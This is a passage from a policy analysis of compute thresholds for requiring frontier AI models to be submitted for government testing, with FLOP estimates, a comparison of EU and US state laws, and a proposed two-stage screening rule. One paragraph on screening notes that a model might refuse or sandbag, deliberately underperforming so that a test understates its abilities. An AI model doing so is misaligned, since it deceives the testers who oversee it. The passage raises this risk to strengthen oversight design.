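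A legal requirement might also make companies less helpful. A statute is unlikely to require cooperation as close as OpenAI's work with AISI in 2025. A company under a legal duty might have its lawyers deal with AISI instead of its engineers, and provide only what the law demanded. This would be a loss, but companies would still have their commercial reasons for cooperating. The law could set a minimum and leave AISI free to agree deeper access with any company that wanted it. AISI could then rely on the legal minimum if a company or its government changed its mind.

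## Setting a compute threshold for submission

A law on mandatory submission has to pick out the models it covers before government testers have examined them. Most lawmakers do this with a compute threshold. Legal duties apply to any model whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a set amount.

### Why lawmakers use training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before it has a model to run capability tests on. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, so the company must plan it and reserve the chips in advance. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) therefore expects companies to estimate the total before the main run begins.

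Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. If it averages half that speed and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs about $112 million. Reaching 10²⁵ costs about $11 million, a large sum for a university or a young start-up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold puts little burden on the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

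Compute does not measure danger, and early supporters of compute thresholds did not claim that it did. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) called it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and treated it as a way to flag models for closer scrutiny. Training compute has since become a poorer guide to capability as well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that improvements increasingly come from work done after initial training and from letting models use more computing power when they answer. Larger training runs still improve models, so training compute remains a reasonable way to decide which models to look at first.

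### Estimating the total

Dense models use all their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to process every token. For these models, a simple rule of thumb gives the compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

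| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes |

The EU uses the lower threshold, 10²⁵. California and a revoked 2023 US order use 10²⁶. The middle row uses the size and token count Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. If the formula captured all the compute, that model would be above the EU's threshold but below California's.

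Many newer models are sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula should count only the active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is one-twentieth of the figure in the table and below both thresholds.

A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 20,000 H100s running for 90 days at half their top speed perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations. They pass 10²⁵ on the 12th day and do not reach 10²⁶.

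The European Commission accepts either method if the company believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when it had actually used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. A submission law could avoid arguments about such cases by requiring companies to give notice once they reach about three-quarters of the threshold.

### What the laws say now

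Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent. The Act presumes that any model above 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, and can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the criteria for doing so concerns compute.

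*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish assessments of catastrophic risk. A well-funded laboratory with no products on sale would therefore have to publish the languages its model supports, but not its findings about the model's ability to help with a biological attack.

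New York has moved towards California's approach. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, as well as models distilled from them. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the cost test and the rule on distilled models and adopts California's revenue test. It exempts academic research at the state's universities.

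| Text | Compute line | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | No revenue test; the company can contest the presumption | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | More duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | More duties above $500 million in revenue | Starts January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | None | Revoked |
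| California SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ | Computing cost above $100 million | Vetoed |

President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (White House, October 2023) required developers to report their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results, but not to submit a model for testing. Its compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was a thousand times lower than its general one. Neither state law has a lower threshold for such models. Both laws cover only models designed for general use, so a specialised biological model could fall outside them however much compute it used.

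Some proposed international agreements would ban training above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four with numerical limits: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Such a wide range makes sense only if the drafters have very different views of how much danger to tolerate. A submission law can set a lower threshold than a ban because mistakenly including a safe model would delay its developer by a few days instead of preventing the model from being trained.

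### What is hard to count

The formula works well for one long training run on ordinary text. Developers now combine several kinds of training, and the laws treat them differently.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Count it, but not the training of separate reward models | Count it |
| Making private synthetic data | Count it, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
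| Making public synthetic data | Leave it out | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model used for distillation | Leave it out | Not mentioned |
| The developer's own later fine-tuning | Count it | Count it |
| Merging existing models | Add their training compute together | Not mentioned |
| Answering users | Leave it out | Not mentioned |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Generating those attempts takes computing power, which a developer will leave out of its count if it applies the formula only to the text the model was first trained on.

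Synthetic data, meaning training material generated by another model, can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a company uses the 405-billion-parameter model from the table to generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion for training the 70-billion-parameter model. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU guidelines count this compute toward the smaller model's total, which rises from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeds the threshold. If the company made the synthetic data public, it could leave the 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP out of the total and keep the model below the threshold.

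This is also a simple form of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The guidelines don't count the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model, although the smaller one benefits from it. New York's abandoned rule would have covered models distilled from a frontier model, whatever their own compute. That would have closed the gap, but it would also have covered a small chatbot that had learned from a frontier model but could do little beyond customer service.

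Compute is easier to count when models are merged. If a company combines the weights of three models that each took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the total under EU rules is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold even though none of the three models did so alone.

A submission law should not rely on compute alone to decide when a modified model needs a new test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the threshold for a whole new model. The vetoed Californian bill instead set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning, according to the California State Assembly. A modification that removes a model's safeguards or gives it a dangerous skill might use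 too little compute to reach either threshold.

Training thresholds also ignore the compute a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or try repeatedly. AISI saw the same effect in its cyber tests, where a larger token budget raised the best models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

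Adding all this run-time computing to the total would make it a measure of the model's popularity, so a homework helper with many users would reach the threshold before a hacking tool with few. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes a trillion tokens a day for its users performs 2 × 10²³ operations daily and would reach 10²⁵ in 50 days. It is better to leave run-time computing out of the trigger and allow the model plenty of it during testing.

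### Which models each line catches

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. As of July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) identified one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported passing 10²⁵ FLOP. It also listed a few others, including GPT-4, that outsiders estimated had done so. By early 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) put the number at around 20. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months.

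The EU also uses a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this threshold and another 126 that might be above it. The 10²⁶ threshold probably covers far fewer models, but developers of closed models rarely publish their compute, so any count depends on outside estimates.

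Some models above the EU's threshold are no longer a serious concern. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably exceeded it, yet even the best models of 2024 could barely complete AISI's beginner-level hacking tasks. Narrow models can also use a lot of compute without posing much risk. The European Commission exempts, for example, chess, weather and image-sharpening models that use 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times its threshold for general-purpose models, because they can do only one kind of task.

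Capable models can also stay below the threshold. DeepSeek described the performance of V3, which it released in December 2024, as comparable to that of leading closed models. It reported that V3 had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion at a time, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data would raise that estimate, but the main training run would have to be three times as large to cross the threshold.

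*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that risk usually varies continuously, while a threshold divides models into two groups. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it is no safer than one trained with 1.01 × 10²⁶. This matters much more if crossing the threshold delays release by a month than if it only requires a short test.

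### Other ways to choose models

California's law requires a yearly review of its definitions, and the criteria for that review are useful for judging any trigger for submission. The reviewers must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how complicated that is to work out, and whether anyone else can check the answer.

| Trigger | Can the developer tell before training? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? | What it misses |
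|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually | For one dense training run | Partly, from chip records | Efficient models and heavy run-time computing |
| Capability test | No | Depends on the test | Yes, with access | Any dangerous ability the test leaves out |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Well-funded laboratories with few sales |
| Spending | Roughly | Needs rules on what counts | Partly, from accounts | Dangerous models that were cheap to train |

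A capability test comes closest to measuring what the government wants to know. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and avoids fixed compute thresholds because the frontier keeps moving. That definition works for a report, but if a law used it, developers couldn't tell at the planning stage whether the law would apply to them. The NSA's classified benchmark has the same drawback.

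Revenue is easy to check but can lag behind a company's growth. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grew from $100 million to $2 billion in revenue during 2027 would not count as large until 2028. Revenue is also a better guide to how much paperwork a company can handle than to whether its model needs testing.

A spending test becomes weaker as computing gets cheaper. If the price of renting chips halved, the $112 million training run would cost $56 million and fall below New York's original $100 million test, although the model would be just as capable. Under a compute threshold, cheaper chips would instead bring in smaller companies, because more of them could afford to train models above it. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between missing capable models and covering more small companies. For a submission law, the second seems better, provided that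 the first step costs a small company little.

### A two-stage rule

A law could use compute to decide which models get a short screening test, and use the result of that test to decide which get full testing. The EU already presumes that models trained with more than a set amount of compute are highly capable, but it leaves the company to argue afterward that its model is less capable. Under a two-stage rule, government testers would assess the model's capability themselves.

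Suppose the law set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that planned to cross it would send a short notice with its compute estimate, the method behind the estimate and the expected release date. Before release, it would give testers five working days to run automated cyber and biology tests on a version with safeguards off and a large run-time compute budget. If the model scored below a set mark, the developer could release it without further testing. If it scored above, the testers would get another 20 working days. A developer with a weather or chess model could ask for an exemption in writing.

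Suppose 40 models a year exceed the compute threshold and five of them are dangerous enough to need full testing. If the screening test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 15% of the others, about ten go on to full testing. Testing would then take about 400 team-days a year, compared with 800 if all 40 had a full 20-day test. But the screening test would miss a dangerous model about once every two years.

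The testers could lower the mark. If the test then caught 98% of the dangerous models but flagged 40% of the others, about 19 models would need full testing, and the work would rise to about 580 team-days. The law would miss about one dangerous model a decade. That seems worth the extra work if the institute has the staff. A smaller institute, such as CAISI, might have to start with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ and lower it as its staff grew.

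A low screening score, like any low score, may understate what a model can do, because a week is too short for much elicitation and the model might refuse or sandbag. The cutoff for full testing should therefore be well below the score that would worry officials, and testers should be able to order full testing if the transcripts look suspicious. They should also expect the screening items to leak, since the items would be run on developers' servers for 40 models a year, and keep their best items for the second stage.

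The notice should come when the developer plans the training run. A run on 20,000 H100s at half their peak speed takes 117 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a law that set its threshold there and required notice only after the model crossed it would give officials almost four months' less warning. The screening test should come much later, after most of the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, because an early checkpoint may lack abilities that the finished model has. If the developer books the test at least 25 working days before the planned release, both stages can fit without delaying it.

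The definition of a model also affects when companies must submit. The EU guidelines treat everything a company develops from one large initial training run as the same model. That makes sense for keeping documents up to date, but under a submission law a company could notify once and then release stronger versions for a year without notifying again. Repeat screening should therefore depend on how much a version has improved rather than how much compute was added.

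### Checking the figures

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and a third jurisdiction relied on companies to report their own compute, and had no independent technical way to check the figures or find undeclared training runs. The simplest remedy is to require two estimates, one based on the model's parameter count and number of training tokens and the other on hardware records, and to investigate when the two differ by more than the permitted error.

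Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model, but its records show 20,000 H100s running for 90 days. The compute estimated from the hardware is almost ten times higher than the reported figure. The developer may reply that most of the chips were running failed experiments, which the EU guidelines let it leave out. Officials would then need logs of individual jobs to see which ones contributed to the model.

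They also need to know where large runs could take place. The 2023 order made owners report computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, if fast enough networks connected the machines. At half speed, such a cluster would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A register of these clusters would make a large undeclared run harder to hide, though it would not show what the chips were doing. Cloud companies could keep records of their biggest customers, an idea that Ansari traces through earlier work on compute governance. Auditors could inspect the records of developers that own their data centres. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

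### Closing the loopholes

A company that stays below a training-compute threshold to avoid the law can look the same as one that is only trying to be efficient. Ansari lists four ways to get a highly capable model without crossing a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more computing at run time. Companies have good commercial reasons to do all four, so a law that punished these methods would discourage cheaper AI as well as evasion.

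Drafters can address the most obvious forms of evasion by counting all the compute that a company and its affiliates put into a model, wherever the training took place. The total should include the compute used to train any merged weights and to generate synthetic data, whether or not the company publishes the data. For distilled models, a lower notification threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, would exempt most small chatbots but cover a strong model distilled from a frontier one.

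The government also needs a way to require testing of a model that falls below every threshold. As in the EU, officials could designate a model based on its capabilities, for example after an unexpectedly high score on a public test. They should have to give reasons, and the designation should trigger the same short screening test that a notice does. Without these limits, developers would face the uncertainty that American companies faced in 2026.

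### When to move the line

A fixed threshold soon falls below the compute used to train frontier models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November 2026 Sacks objected to a proposed American safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He said it was about 100 times below the level of leading models and could burden smaller developers and favor richer ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years, so 10²⁵ FLOP was roughly the frontier in mid-2023.

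*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a similar complaint from France and Germany, which wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the number without a new law. In February 2026 it had a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), but by April it had not committed to a change. California's procedure is more regular but slower, because its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027 and the legislature then decides.

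Raising the threshold makes sense if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, but less sense if it is meant to find dangerous ones. As training methods improve, developers can get more capability from the same compute, so a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP may be much better at hacking than GPT-4 was. AISI has found open-weight models matching closed ones that are only four to seven months older. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

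Sacks' objection is strong against a law that puts every duty on every model above 10²⁵, but much weaker against one that requires only a notice and a week of access from a small developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that any threshold written into law be open to change, and a two-stage rule would produce the evidence for changing it. If models just above the threshold often failed the screening test, officials would have reason to lower it. If those models always passed, officials could consider raising it, though not too soon. Even if 25 in a row passed and the test never missed a dangerous model, the true share of dangerous models in that group could still be as high as 11%.
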